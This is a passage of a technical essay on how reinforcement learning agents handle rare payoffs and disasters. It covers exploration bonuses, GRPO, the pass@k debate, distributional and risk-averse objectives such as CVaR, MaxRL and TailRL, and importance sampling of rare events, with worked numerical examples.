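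People show a similar pattern. In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev (2013) gave 20 students a grid of 144 unmarked keys and let them press one key in each of 100 trials. Only the first press of a key had a payoff. In one game, pressing a new key usually lost the student 1 shekel but had a one in ten chance of gaining 10, for an average gain of 0.1. In the other, it usually gained 1 shekel but had a one in ten chance of losing 10, for an average loss of 0.1. The best strategy was therefore to keep trying new keys in the first game and avoid them in the second, but by the last 20 trials the students chose new keys 31 per cent of the time in the first game and 69 per cent in the second.

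The hot stove effect doesn't fully explain this result. The students' average payoff from new keys was 0.08 in the treasure game and −0.32 in the disaster game, so many had sampled the rare events and still underweighted them. Teodorescu and Erev suggest that people rely on a few past experiences at a time. A learner with a large constant step size does something similar, since its estimate mostly reflects recent outcomes.

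### The combination lock

The agent cannot make the jackpot gamble pay more often, but some payoffs are rare only because the agent has not yet learned to reach them. The standard example is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. In a simple version, the agent chooses between two actions at each of H steps. One action leads to the next step and the other to a dead end. The agent receives a reward only if it makes all H choices correctly.

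Random play opens an H-step lock with probability 2^−H, so the expected wait is about 2^H runs (*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). The chance is about one in a million for 20 steps, the same as for the twenty coin flips, and about one in a trillion for 40. But an agent that knows the combination wins every time, so a prize of 10 behind the lock is worth as much per run as the jackpot gamble.

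Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at zero. Every failed run also returns zero, so the estimates don't change, and the agent doesn't learn which combinations it has tried. Policy gradient methods have the same problem, because the gradient is nearly zero when success is this rare. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that in a chain similar to the lock, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the chain's length, so an algorithm that searches for a point with a small gradient could return its starting policy as the solution.

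An agent can do much better if it records where it has been. If it can recognise each step and the combination stays the same, it can return to the furthest step it has reached and try a new action there. Each wrong choice uses up one run, so it opens a 20-step lock in at most 21 runs. The record helps only if the agent's observations reveal its position. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a lock whose observations reveal almost nothing about the combination. The agent must then rely on rewards, and even access to resets doesn't make learning efficient.

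Plain random exploration is enough in some environments. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties that limit how many samples Q-learning needs when it explores randomly, and relates them to common benchmarks. Success on such benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent would open a long combination lock.

### Rare opportunities and deceptive rewards

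*Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, André and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes sparse rewards, which a poor policy may never reach, from rare events, which eventually happen whatever the agent does. Its experiment concerns rare events. An agent meets possible partners one at a time and decides how much to invest and whom to accept. A partner is willing to cooperate with probability p, and all other meetings give no reward. The run ends when two partners agree, and the best reward is 50.

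The study compared PPO, a policy gradient method, with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. CMA-ES generates 14 candidate policies, runs each once, ranks them by total reward and moves its search towards the better ones. When every partner was willing, both methods came close to 50. When only one in ten was willing, CMA-ES still averaged 46.2, while PPO averaged 35.7 with a large neural network and 24.9 with a small one. PPO learned from batches of 4,000 steps, and most of those steps now gave no reward. CMA-ES used only the total reward from each run, so the steps without reward made little difference.

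The experiment is limited evidence about very rare payoffs, because its rarest events had a probability of one in ten and Ecoffet and colleagues lengthened the runs as events became rarer, so that an agent could still expect up to 100 willing partners. CMA-ES would not solve the jackpot example. If each run had a single choice, the sure reward would outrank the gamble in all but one in a million comparisons, however large the prize, because CMA-ES uses only the ranking. A run would need about three million choices before a candidate that always gambled had a 95 per cent chance of beating one that never did.

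An agent can abandon a payoff even when it isn't rare. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained the policy gradient method A2C on games whose early rewards lead away from the best strategy. In DeceptiCoins, the agent chooses between a path with nearby coins and a longer path with more coins, and cannot turn back. A2C learned the better path on the two smaller levels but chose the nearby coins on the largest.

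In Invest, a game tested by Bontrager and colleagues, the agent can give points to three bankers who later return more. One turns 3 points into 5 after 30 time steps, another turns 7 into 15 after 60, and the last turns 5 into 10 after 90. Before training, the agent bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid the immediate loss, abandoned the bankers one after another, and later returned only to the one who repaid soonest. The agent had sampled these good investments but dropped them because it did not connect the later payment with the earlier loss. An agent might abandon other long-delayed rewards for the same reason. Bontrager and colleagues used default settings and acknowledged that newer methods might solve the games they tested.

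### Paying to try the unfamiliar

An agent can avoid the hot stove effect by treating an unfamiliar option as good until evidence shows otherwise. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. R-max, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz's 2002 algorithm, treats any action the agent has tried fewer than m times in a state as leading to the highest possible reward. After m tries, it uses the results instead, so the agent either earns high rewards or learns something new.

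Count-based methods add to the reward a bonus that shrinks with repeated tries, such as β/√n after n tries. *PC-PG* (2020) combines a bonus with a policy gradient. It keeps its earlier policies and records which states and actions they have covered. A poorly covered action receives a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible return if no single reward exceeds 1, and a well-covered action receives none. In tests on a version of the combination lock, PPO solved only the shortest lock, which had two steps, while PC-PG solved every length tested.

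These bonuses work on the lock because each further step is new to the agent, but the jackpot gamble soon becomes familiar. With a bonus of β/√n, the agent stops gambling after at most about β² losses, because the bonus no longer makes up for forgoing the sure reward of 1. It would need a β of about 1,700 to keep gambling for three million tries, whereas the lock requires only a few tries of each action at each step.

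An optimistic agent can be patient enough to find the jackpot, but then a mugger can exploit it. Suppose it judges an option by the highest value its data still allow, and considers prizes up to U possible. By the 3/N rule, the winning probability could still be about 3/n after n losses, so the agent keeps paying a price c per try as long as

3U/n > c

The agent gives up after about 3U/c tries, where c is the price of each try, so it pays about 3U in total whatever the price. In the jackpot example, U is 10,000,000 and c is 1, so the agent gambles up to 30 million times. If the jackpot exists, the agent will almost certainly have won it by then, but if the offer is false, it will have lost 30 million. A mugger who asked for 5 each time could take money from it about six million times.

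The designer sets U, the ceiling on payoffs, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more than U. Without a ceiling, the agent never stops paying. Optimism therefore needs the same limit on payoff size that philosophers proposed as a defence against Pascal's mugger, but a low limit would make the agent stop searching too soon to find the real jackpot.

The number of muggings also depends on how the agent generalises. If it keeps a separate estimate for each person, the mugger can return under another name and start again. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a new option can surprise a learner that has judged all earlier options well. If the options are unrelated, each one can be a surprise. If rewards depend linearly on d features, the eluder dimension grows roughly in proportion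 to d, so an agent that recognises what muggers have in common can soon refuse strangers. But the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with d even when the model is a single neuron of a common type. These results assume rewards between 0 and 1.

Optimism can also make an agent ignore information it could get with little loss of reward. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example with many ordinary actions and a few "cheating" actions, whose small penalties encode the number of the best ordinary action in binary. Twenty cheating actions are enough to identify the best of about a million ordinary ones. An optimistic learner never takes them, because they are already ruled out as the best action, and tests the ordinary ones instead. Similarly, an optimistic agent might keep paying a mugger to see what happens when it could pay a small fee to check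 his story.

In the disaster example, optimism doesn't protect the agent before the first loss. An optimistic agent judges an untried action by how good it might be, which encourages it to take the dangerous one. An agent that judged actions by the worst value its data allowed would avoid the dangerous action, but it would also avoid harmless actions it had never tried and never learn that they were safe.

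### When every answer in a group fails

Exploration is especially important in GRPO because the method compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If all 16 answers to a prompt earn 0, the average is 0 and so is every answer's advantage. The group then produces no gradient, apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one in 63 groups of 16 answers contains a success.

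A group in which every answer earns the same positive reward also produces no gradient. Once a model has learned to take the sure reward in the jackpot example, almost every group consists of sixteen rewards of 1, and nothing pushes it to try the gamble again.

Comparing answers with each other can also cancel the learning signal from a disaster. Suppose the dangerous action has become so likely that all 16 answers take it, and one ends in disaster. That answer has an advantage of −3.87 and the others have 0.26 each, which add up to zero. If the answers are identical, their advantages act on the same parameters in the same way, so the first update cancels exactly and the model learns nothing. If their wording differs, the model learns to avoid the wording that happened to precede the disaster. Leaving out the division by the spread would not help, because the advantages would still add up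 to zero. A method with a separate value estimate of 1.1 as its baseline would instead give the disaster an advantage of about −10,000,000, unless the software clipped it.

### New solutions or sharper old ones

Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model solutions it almost never produces. They usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^k.

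*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already find, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

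A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt at each problem, the average chance of success is 5 per cent for the original model and 45 per cent for the trained model. With 128 attempts at each, the average chance of at least one success is 99.9 per cent for the original model and 50 per cent for the trained model.

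Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) replied in *ProRL* that earlier experiments had trained for too short a time on too few kinds of task. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that its success rate with one attempt per problem rose by 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed in every attempt. On others, particularly in mathematics, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank.

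Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to the measure itself in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, arguing that original models often reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required sound reasoning, as judged by another language model, the trained model stayed ahead on the AIME mathematics competitions for up to 1,024 attempts. The objection is serious for AIME because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the correct answer.

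Neither side's tests can establish that a solution was absent from the original model. A solution with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, so it would look new if training made it common. Training directly on that problem would rarely find the solution either, since the chance of even one success in ten groups of 16 attempts is about one in 6,000. ProRL's gains therefore more plausibly came from skills learned on easier problems, which raised the chance of success on harder ones until their groups began to contain correct answers. This cannot happen with a payoff whose probability stays at one in a million whatever the agent learns.

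### Testing whether more exploration helps

Researchers could compare a 20-step lock with the jackpot gamble, since random play finds each payoff about once in a million tries. Some agents would explore at random, and others would receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The researchers would record whether each agent ever received the payoff and whether it was still pursuing that payoff at the end of training. If the bonus helped with the lock but not with the gamble, it would remove the insensitivity to rare payoffs only when the agent can learn to reach them.

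The same experiment should include a gamble that never pays off, to measure how much the agent loses on false offers, and the disaster example, to count the losses that exploration causes. More exploration would be a convincing remedy only if the agent found the real jackpot without accepting every false offer or suffering many disasters.

A language model assigns a probability to any given text, so researchers can calculate its chance of writing a particular answer without waiting for a success, even if that chance is one in a billion. If a puzzle has only one valid answer and the model writes no reasoning, this probability is its whole chance of success. Researchers could then train copies of the model on puzzles of different initial difficulty, with and without easier related puzzles, and compare ordinary training with objectives that reward rare successes more heavily. If copies trained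 without the easier puzzles improved only where the expected number of sampled successes was around one or more, sampling would be what limits learning. If adding the easier puzzles lowered that threshold by several orders of magnitude, generalisation would matter more than the amount of random exploration.

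## Learning the whole distribution of returns, or optimising its tails

Exploration determines whether an agent ever receives a rare payoff, and the agent's objective determines how much that payoff counts. Most of the agents discussed so far estimate only the average return of each action, so a value of 10 could mean a certain 10 points or a one-in-a-million chance of ten million. Some researchers instead train agents to learn the full distribution of returns. Others change the objective to give more weight to the worst or best outcomes.

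### Fixed returns, learned probabilities

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, start from an equation that resembles the temporal-difference rule but relates whole distributions:

Z(s, a) = R + γZ(s′, a′)

Z is the random return after action a in state s, and the equals sign means both sides have the same distribution. The C51 algorithm approximates the distribution of Z with 51 fixed returns, and its network learns a probability for each. In the Atari experiments, these returns ran from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.4.

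To update the distribution, the program multiplies each fixed return at the next state by γ and adds the reward. It moves any result outside the range to the nearest end, then splits each result's probability between the two closest fixed returns. Like two-hot encoding, this preserves the average of results within the range.

C51 would record the jackpot as 10, the highest return it can represent, and so value the gamble at 0.00001. It would record the disaster as −10 and value the dangerous action at about 1.09999. The agent would therefore refuse the gamble and take the dangerous action, even if it trained long enough to learn the odds perfectly. If the software also caps each reward at 1, as DQN did, the recorded jackpot is even smaller.

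A designer could widen the range to ten million in each direction. The fixed returns would then be 400,000 apart, and the network would represent the sure reward as a 2.5-in-a-million chance of 400,000. The averages would still be correct in principle, and no single sample could cause an enormous update, because the network learns probabilities between 0 and 1. But an error of one in a million in the highest return's probability would change the gamble's estimated value by 10.

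C51 still chooses the action with the highest average return, but its median score across 57 Atari games was 178 per cent of the human score, compared with 79 per cent for DQN. It did especially well in Venture and Private Eye, where rewards are sparse. Bellemare and colleagues suggest that learning distributions helps an agent pass information about rare events back to earlier states. As with temporal-difference learning, this could help with rewards at the end of a long path, but not with the single-step jackpot gamble.

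Bellemare and colleagues also stress that the distribution describes randomness in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about the environment. After 100,000 losing gambles, C51 would put nearly all the probability on a return of 0, so it is no better than a plain average at accounting for a prize that has not yet appeared.

### Fixed probabilities, learned returns

*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) avoids the fixed range by reversing the arrangement. Its algorithm, QR-DQN, fixes a set of probability levels and learns the return at each one. The return at level 0.9, for example, should be higher than 90 per cent of all returns. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the levels for N such quantiles as

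τᵢ = (2i − 1) / 2N

With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.0025 and the highest is 0.9975. The value of an action is the average of its 200 learned returns.

The learning rule compares a sampled return with the current estimate. If u is the sample minus the estimate, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) gives the loss as

τ|u| if u is positive, and (1 − τ)|u| if u is negative

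A gradient step therefore raises the estimate by ητ after a higher sample and lowers it by η(1 − τ) after a lower one, where η is the step size. At τ = 0.9975, the rises and falls balance when one sample in 400 is higher than the estimate. QR-DQN smooths the loss for small errors, but this makes almost no difference here.

A jackpot appears once in a million gambles, so even the highest quantile stays at practically 0. All 200 quantiles of the dangerous action stay at 1.1. This agent behaves much like a Nicolausian discounter with a threshold of one in 400. Longer training doesn't lower this threshold, although it does lower the threshold of a learner that averages its samples.

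Using more quantiles would allow the method to capture a one-in-a-million reward of 10,000,000. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* notes that increasing N, the number of quantiles, makes the algorithm better at distinguishing improbable events at both ends of the distribution. The highest quantile level exceeds 0.999999 only when N is greater than 500,000. Just above that number, one quantile converges to 10,000,000 and the gamble's estimated value is about 20, twice its true value. More data cannot remove this bias, but the estimate is correct with a million quantiles.

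Quantile estimates are very stable because one jackpot can raise a quantile by at most one step, whether it pays ten million or ten trillion. In the St. Petersburg game, where the average prize never settles, an agent with 200 quantiles would value each play at about 10 and keep that value however long it played. The value stays steady because the quantiles leave out most of the rare, enormous prizes that make the game's expected value infinite.

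### Averaging the worst outcomes

An agent that has learned a distribution doesn't have to rank actions by their average. A common alternative is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α(R)]

Here q_α is the return at level α, so α = 0.05 means the worst 5 per cent of returns. If many returns tie at q_α, as in the disaster example, the calculation includes only enough of them to fill the 5 per cent.

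The worst 5 per cent of the dangerous action's outcomes contain every disaster, and the rest are ordinary returns of 1.1:

(0.000001 × −10,000,000 + 0.049999 × 1.1) / 0.05 ≈ −199

The ordinary average is about −8.9, so CVaR makes the disaster count about twenty times as much. The jackpot gamble scores 0, however large the jackpot, because the worst 5 per cent of its outcomes all return 0.

Like the earlier worst-case agent, a CVaR agent is therefore immune to promises but especially vulnerable to threats. Suppose it gives a probability p, smaller than 0.05, to a threatened loss of U. If it refuses to pay, its CVaR is −pU/0.05, so it will pay up to 20pU to avert the threat. An agent that maximises average return would pay only up to pU.

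Exponential utility has a similar asymmetry, but it can be far more extreme. The agent replaces each return R with −e^(−λR) and averages the results, where a larger λ means more aversion to risk. Converted back to ordinary rewards, the value of an action is

−(1/λ) log E[e^(−λR)]

With λ = 0.01, the jackpot gamble is worth at most 0.0001, however large the prize. The dangerous action is worth almost −10,000,000, as if the disaster were certain. If a mugger threatened this agent with a one in 10 quadrillion chance of losing 10,000, the agent would pay up to about 6,300 to avoid it. With λ = 0.00000001, the dangerous action is worth −9.4, close to its average. The designer's choice of λ determines whether the agent behaves almost like an ordinary maximiser or almost like one that considers only the worst case.

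The sure reward is worth 1 under every objective in this table, which assumes that the agent knows the odds.

| Objective | Jackpot gamble | Dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 10 | −8.9 |
| Average with C51's range of −10 to 10 | 0.00001 | 1.09999 |
| Average of 200 quantiles | About 0 | 1.1 |
| CVaR of the worst 5 per cent | 0 | −199 |
| Exponential utility, λ = 0.01 | 0.0001 | Almost −10,000,000 |

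Like the other objectives, CVaR and exponential utility make the agent avoid the disaster only if it appears in the data. If one disaster appears in 100,000 tries, the sample CVaR falls to about −2,000, ten times its true value. Risk aversion makes the agent react more strongly to a disaster it has seen, which also increases the error when it saw one by bad luck.

### Blindness to success

Training on the worst outcomes has another problem, even when no outcomes are rare. A standard policy gradient method for CVaR samples a batch of runs and learns only from the worst fraction α. It weights each of these runs by R − q, where R is the run's return and q is the return at the cut-off.

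Suppose a policy takes the sure reward half the time and the jackpot gamble half the time. In a batch of 400, about 200 runs return 1 and 200 return 0. The worst 5 per cent are twenty runs that all return 0, and the cut-off is also 0, so every weight is 0. The agent keeps gambling half the time, although the sure reward has the better CVaR, because the update excludes the runs that took the sure reward.

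Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success. They prove that if a share β of a policy's returns tie at the bottom, and β is greater than α, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

n e^(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of runs in a batch. With a million updates, batches of 400, α at 5 per cent and β at 25 per cent, this is less than one in ten million. Greenberg and colleagues report similar limitations in distributional methods that optimise CVaR.

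Their remedy is to start with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every run, and gradually lower α to the intended level over the first 80 per cent of training. With α = 1, the cut-off in a typical early batch of the jackpot example is 1, so losing gambles get a weight of −1 and the agent learns to take the sure reward.

But the same remedy is harmful in the disaster example. While α is 1, the cut-off in a typical batch is 1.1, so the sure reward gets a weight of −0.1 and the policy moves towards the dangerous action. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their schedule reduces risk aversion. They compensate by sampling difficult conditions more often than they normally occur, which requires some control over the training environment.

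CeSoR combines the gradual schedule with the changed sampling. It was tested in a maze with a short path and a long one. On the short path, the agent had a 20 per cent chance of meeting a guard and losing 32 points on average. Reaching the target earned 16 points. The long path had the better CVaR at the 5 per cent level, but the standard CVaR method never learned it. Up to half the runs in a batch took the long path, but none was among the worst 5 per cent, which were the only runs the method learned from. CeSoR learned the long path. With the gradual schedule alone, the agent chose the short path, and with the changed sampling alone, it still ignored the successful runs.

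In a driving game, CeSoR followed another car that occasionally braked hard. Its average cost over the worst 1 per cent of runs was 28 per cent lower than the other methods', and it avoided the rare accidents that an agent trained on average return had. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even on CVaR. In a third test, which involved allocating computer servers, the standard method always used eight servers, while CeSoR normally used five and added more when demand peaked.

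These results show that a risk-averse objective can fail for reasons unrelated to rarity, and that Greenberg and colleagues' method fixes this in small simulations. They are weaker evidence about one-in-a-million disasters, because the other car braked hard in about one run in 25 (a 0.2 per cent chance at each of its 20 decisions).

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Extreme-value methods try to estimate the part of a distribution that lies beyond the data. They rely on a theorem that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follow a curve from a single family. A statistician can fit one of these curves to the moderately large losses and extend it to larger ones.

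Suppose an agent has made 100,000 tries, and 100 of them lost more than 1,000. Suppose also that, among those 100, the chance of a loss above x falls as (1,000/x)². The estimated chance per try of losing more than x is then

0.001 × (1,000/x)²

The estimated probability of a larger loss falls to one in a million at a loss of about 32,000, so the agent can allow for a loss it has probably not sampled. The estimate is rough. With 100 large losses, the standard error of the tail exponent is about 0.2, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 18,000 to 75,000 for the one-in-a-million loss.

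The method works only if large losses continue the pattern of smaller ones. That assumption may be reasonable for floods or market crashes. In the disaster example, every try before the first disaster returns 1.1, so there is no pattern to extend. A mugger's promise has the same problem, because small favours from strangers are poor evidence of how often they grant magical ones.

### Giving rare successes more weight

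An agent could also average its best 5 per cent of outcomes. It would then value the jackpot gamble at 200 and the dangerous action at 1.1, so it would take both. Two methods for language models, MaxRL and TailRL, also favour the upper tail, but by giving more weight to rare successes.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces MaxRL for tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem with probability p, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p and MaxRL aims to maximise log p. The gradients differ by a factor of 1/p:

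∇ log p = (1/p) ∇p

A problem the model solves once in a thousand attempts therefore gets a thousand times the weight it would otherwise have. The logarithm also has an expansion in terms of repeated failures:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Since (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail, the gradient of log p is the sum, over all k ≥ 1, of the gradient of pass@k divided by k. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the gradient of pass@1.

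The algorithm changes one step of a plain policy gradient. For a group of N answers, it adds up the gradients of the log-probabilities of the correct ones and divides by the number of correct answers, K, instead of by N. If K is 0, there is no update. The average effect follows from two facts. A group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the average update in such a group is ∇ log p. Multiplying them gives

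[(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p] ∇p

The factor in front of ∇p can never exceed N. For a one-in-a-million success, the weights are as follows.

| Method | Weight on ∇p |
|---|---|
| Average reward | 1 |
| GRPO with groups of 16 | About 3.9 |
| MaxRL with groups of 16 | 16 |
| The full logarithm | 1,000,000 |

Getting even half of the full weight would take about 693,000 answers per problem, which is also the number needed for a 50% chance of sampling one success. A practical version of MaxRL subtracts a baseline, which reduces the maximum weight to N − 1. *RL2ML* (2026), which builds on MaxRL, keeps the exact match between the number of answers sampled and the objective optimised.

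On mazes, a small model trained with MaxRL on 4 attempts per maze did better than one trained with RLOO on 128. RLOO is a policy gradient method that compares each answer with the average of the others. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters matched or beat GRPO models when given a single attempt. With many attempts, MaxRL improved on both the original model and the GRPO model in seven of eight comparisons. Some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from maximising the average reward.

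MaxRL does not extend directly to rewards of different sizes. If only one answer in a group earned a reward, dividing by the group's average reward would cancel the size of that reward, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does.

Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to rewards between 0 and 1. Their method, TailRL, treats every possible threshold t as a separate test that an answer passes if its reward is higher than t. If p(t) is the chance of passing, the average reward is the area under p(t), and TailRL maximises the area under its logarithm:

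average reward = ∫₀¹ p(t) dt

TailRL objective = ∫₀¹ log p(t) dt

For each threshold, the program divides one unit of credit equally among the answers that pass. Suppose four answers earn 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. All four share the credit for thresholds below 0.1, so each gets 0.025. The best answer gets all the credit for thresholds from 0.1 to 1, which brings its total to 0.925. A plain policy gradient would give the best answer a weight of 0.25 and the others 0.025 each.

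Ramasubramanian and colleagues varied how often the initial model found the shortest path through a maze, from about 1 per cent of attempts down to 0.01 per cent. With groups of 16 attempts, TailRL learned reliably from the weakest initial models, whereas GRPO and RLOO did not. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, about one group in 625 contains a shortest path. The model also received partial credit for getting closer to the goal, so it could improve before it found the shortest path. The experiment shows that a better objective makes more use of scarce successes, but not that a model can learn from a payoff it never sampled.

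Another experiment resembles the jackpot example more closely. A language model had to rewrite slow programs to make them faster. Copying the original earned a safe reward of 1, a faster correct program earned a reward equal to its speed-up, and an incorrect program earned 0. At the start, only 2.1 per cent of attempts were both correct and faster. GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, with average rewards just below 1. TailRL produced more incorrect programs but raised its average reward to 2.92. On test problems, the best of TailRL's 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, while the other two methods produced no improvement. GRPO and RLOO did worse even on average reward, probably because they abandoned risky rewrites before learning to write good ones.

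TailRL gives a reward extra weight for being rare, but otherwise counts it in proportion to its size, up to a ceiling that the designer sets. To fit the jackpot under a ceiling of 1, the designer must divide every reward by 10,000,000, which reduces the sure reward to 0.0000001. If a group of 16 contains eight answers of each kind on average, the expected update then favours the gamble by about 80 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for a plain policy gradient. However, wins are as rare as under GRPO, and every group without one pushes the policy towards the sure reward.

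The limit on the number of answers also protects TailRL from bad gambles. Suppose the jackpot is only 1,000, so that the gamble is worth 0.001 on average. If the policy gambles with probability g, the full objective, after scaling, is approximately

0.001 log(1 − g) + 0.999 log g + a constant

The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the one-in-a-million odds only add a constant to the objective. The objective is highest at g = 0.999, so an agent with unlimited samples would nearly always take this terrible gamble. With groups of 16, the weight on the win is at most 16, and the agent correctly learns to refuse the gamble.

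Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that an answer always earns the same reward, so a high reward is rare only because the model rarely writes the answer that earns it. Training can make that answer common, so it makes sense to give its initial probability little importance. They did not design TailRL for gambles like the mugger's, where accepting the promise more often does not make it more likely to come true.

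### Separate weights for extreme outcomes

Animals may treat rare extremes separately from ordinary results. In a laboratory task, 20 rats chose repeatedly among four ports that delivered sugar pellets or time-outs. Some ports could yield a jackpot of 80 pellets and some a time-out of 240 seconds, each with a probability below 1 per cent. Thirteen rats almost completely avoided the ports with the long time-out but only partly favoured those with the jackpot, even though these choices meant worse ordinary results.

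Standard Q-learning failed to reproduce this asymmetry. A better model kept separate running averages of gains and losses for each port o, and added fixed terms for the extremes:

V(o) = λ₁G(o) + λ₂L(o) + γ₁J(o) + γ₂D(o)

G is the average gain and L is the average loss. J is 1 if the port can yield a jackpot and 0 otherwise, and D is defined the same way for the long time-out. The researchers fitted the weights λ₁, λ₂, γ₁ and γ₂ to each rat's choices. For 17 of the 20 rats, the best model included at least one of the separate weights for extremes.

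The rats' caution resembles that of a CVaR agent, but it was a response to extremes they had already experienced over 41 sessions. The researchers also placed the option with jackpots and no long time-outs at each rat's favourite port, which may explain part of the pattern, although most rats used several ports. The model describes the rats' choices but doesn't explain how a rat learns which ports are dangerous. An engineer who copied it would have to supply J and D, and its weights would stay the same even if the time-out became ten times longer.

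### Testing whether an objective can value an unsampled tail

If two environments produce the same training data, an agent that learns only from those data cannot treat them differently, whatever its objective. Researchers could use this to separate the effect of the objective from that of the agent's assumptions. They would build two simulators in which losses of each size up to 1,000 are equally frequent in both. Larger losses would continue the same pattern in the first simulator and never occur in the second, so a risky action would be worse than a safe one only in the first.

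The researchers would then train agents on identical data with every loss above 1,000 removed. Some agents would maximise the average, some CVaR and some exponential utility, and others would extend a fitted curve beyond the data. Each agent should make the same choice in both simulators and so be wrong in one of them. If an agent chose correctly in both, it would have found some other difference between them, such as an icy road that appears only where large losses are possible. The researchers could remove that cue and repeat the test.

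A second version would put 0, 1, 10 or 100 of the larger losses back into the data. If CVaR agents became more cautious than average-maximising agents only after the first such loss, the benefit of the CVaR objective would depend on sampling the tail. If they were more cautious even with none, the researchers should check whether they also avoided the risky action in the harmless simulator. If so, they would be reacting to the moderate losses, and their caution would not depend on the size of the larger losses, which they had never seen.

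## Putting rare disasters into the training data

Developers can also add missing losses to an agent's data. If a disaster is too rare to turn up in training, they can program a simulator to produce it far more often than it happens in the real world. The agent then has plenty of disasters to learn from, and importance sampling keeps it from treating them as common by giving each one less weight, so that the average stays correct.

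### Changing the odds in a simulator

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combined importance sampling with temporal-difference learning. They consider events that strike whatever the agent does, such as a gust of wind that rolls a robot over. Most of the time the environment follows its ordinary dynamics f. With a small probability ε, it jumps to a rare-event state drawn from a separate distribution g:

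p(s′ | s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′ | s, a) + ε g(s′ | s)

The definition covers only rare events that have a large effect on the value of some state, since a learner can safely ignore the rest.

In the simulator, the event happens at a higher rate ε̂, while f and g stay as they are. In its simplest form, the learner multiplies each target by a weight w:

V(s) ← V(s) + η [w(r + γV(s′)) − V(s)]

w = ε/ε̂ after a rare event

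w = (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after an ordinary transition

If the simulator produces an event a thousand times too often, each occurrence counts a thousandth as much.

Any rate strictly between 0 and 1 gives the right average, but some rates give much noisier estimates than others. Frank and colleagues sample the event in proportion to its contribution to the state's value. T is the part of the value that comes from the rare event, which is its probability times the average return that follows it. U is the part that comes from ordinary transitions. The rate is then

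ε̂ = |T| / (|T| + |U|)

The algorithm starts with a rate of one half and revises T and U as results come in. It keeps the rate slightly away from 0 and 1 so it never stops sampling either kind of transition. Frank and colleagues prove that its estimates converge, whether they are stored in a table or are linear in a set of features.

### The disaster example at even odds

Suppose the simulator makes the disaster follow half of all tries of the dangerous action. (Here the event depends on the action, but a simulator can raise the rate after one action only.) The weight is 0.000002 for a disaster and 1.999998 for an ordinary result:

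disaster: −10,000,000 × 0.000002 = −20

ordinary result: 1.1 × 1.999998 ≈ 2.2

average: (−20 + 2.2) / 2 = −8.9

This value is correct, and the agent finds it in very few tries. With the proportional rule, T is −10 and U is 1.1, so the simulator produces the disaster about 90 per cent of the time.

| Share of tries with a disaster | Weighted disaster | Weighted ordinary result | Tries for a typical error of 10% |
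|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | −10,000,000 | 1.1 | About 126 million |
| 50% | −20 | 2.2 | About 160 |
| 90.1% | −11.1 | 11.1 | About 56 |

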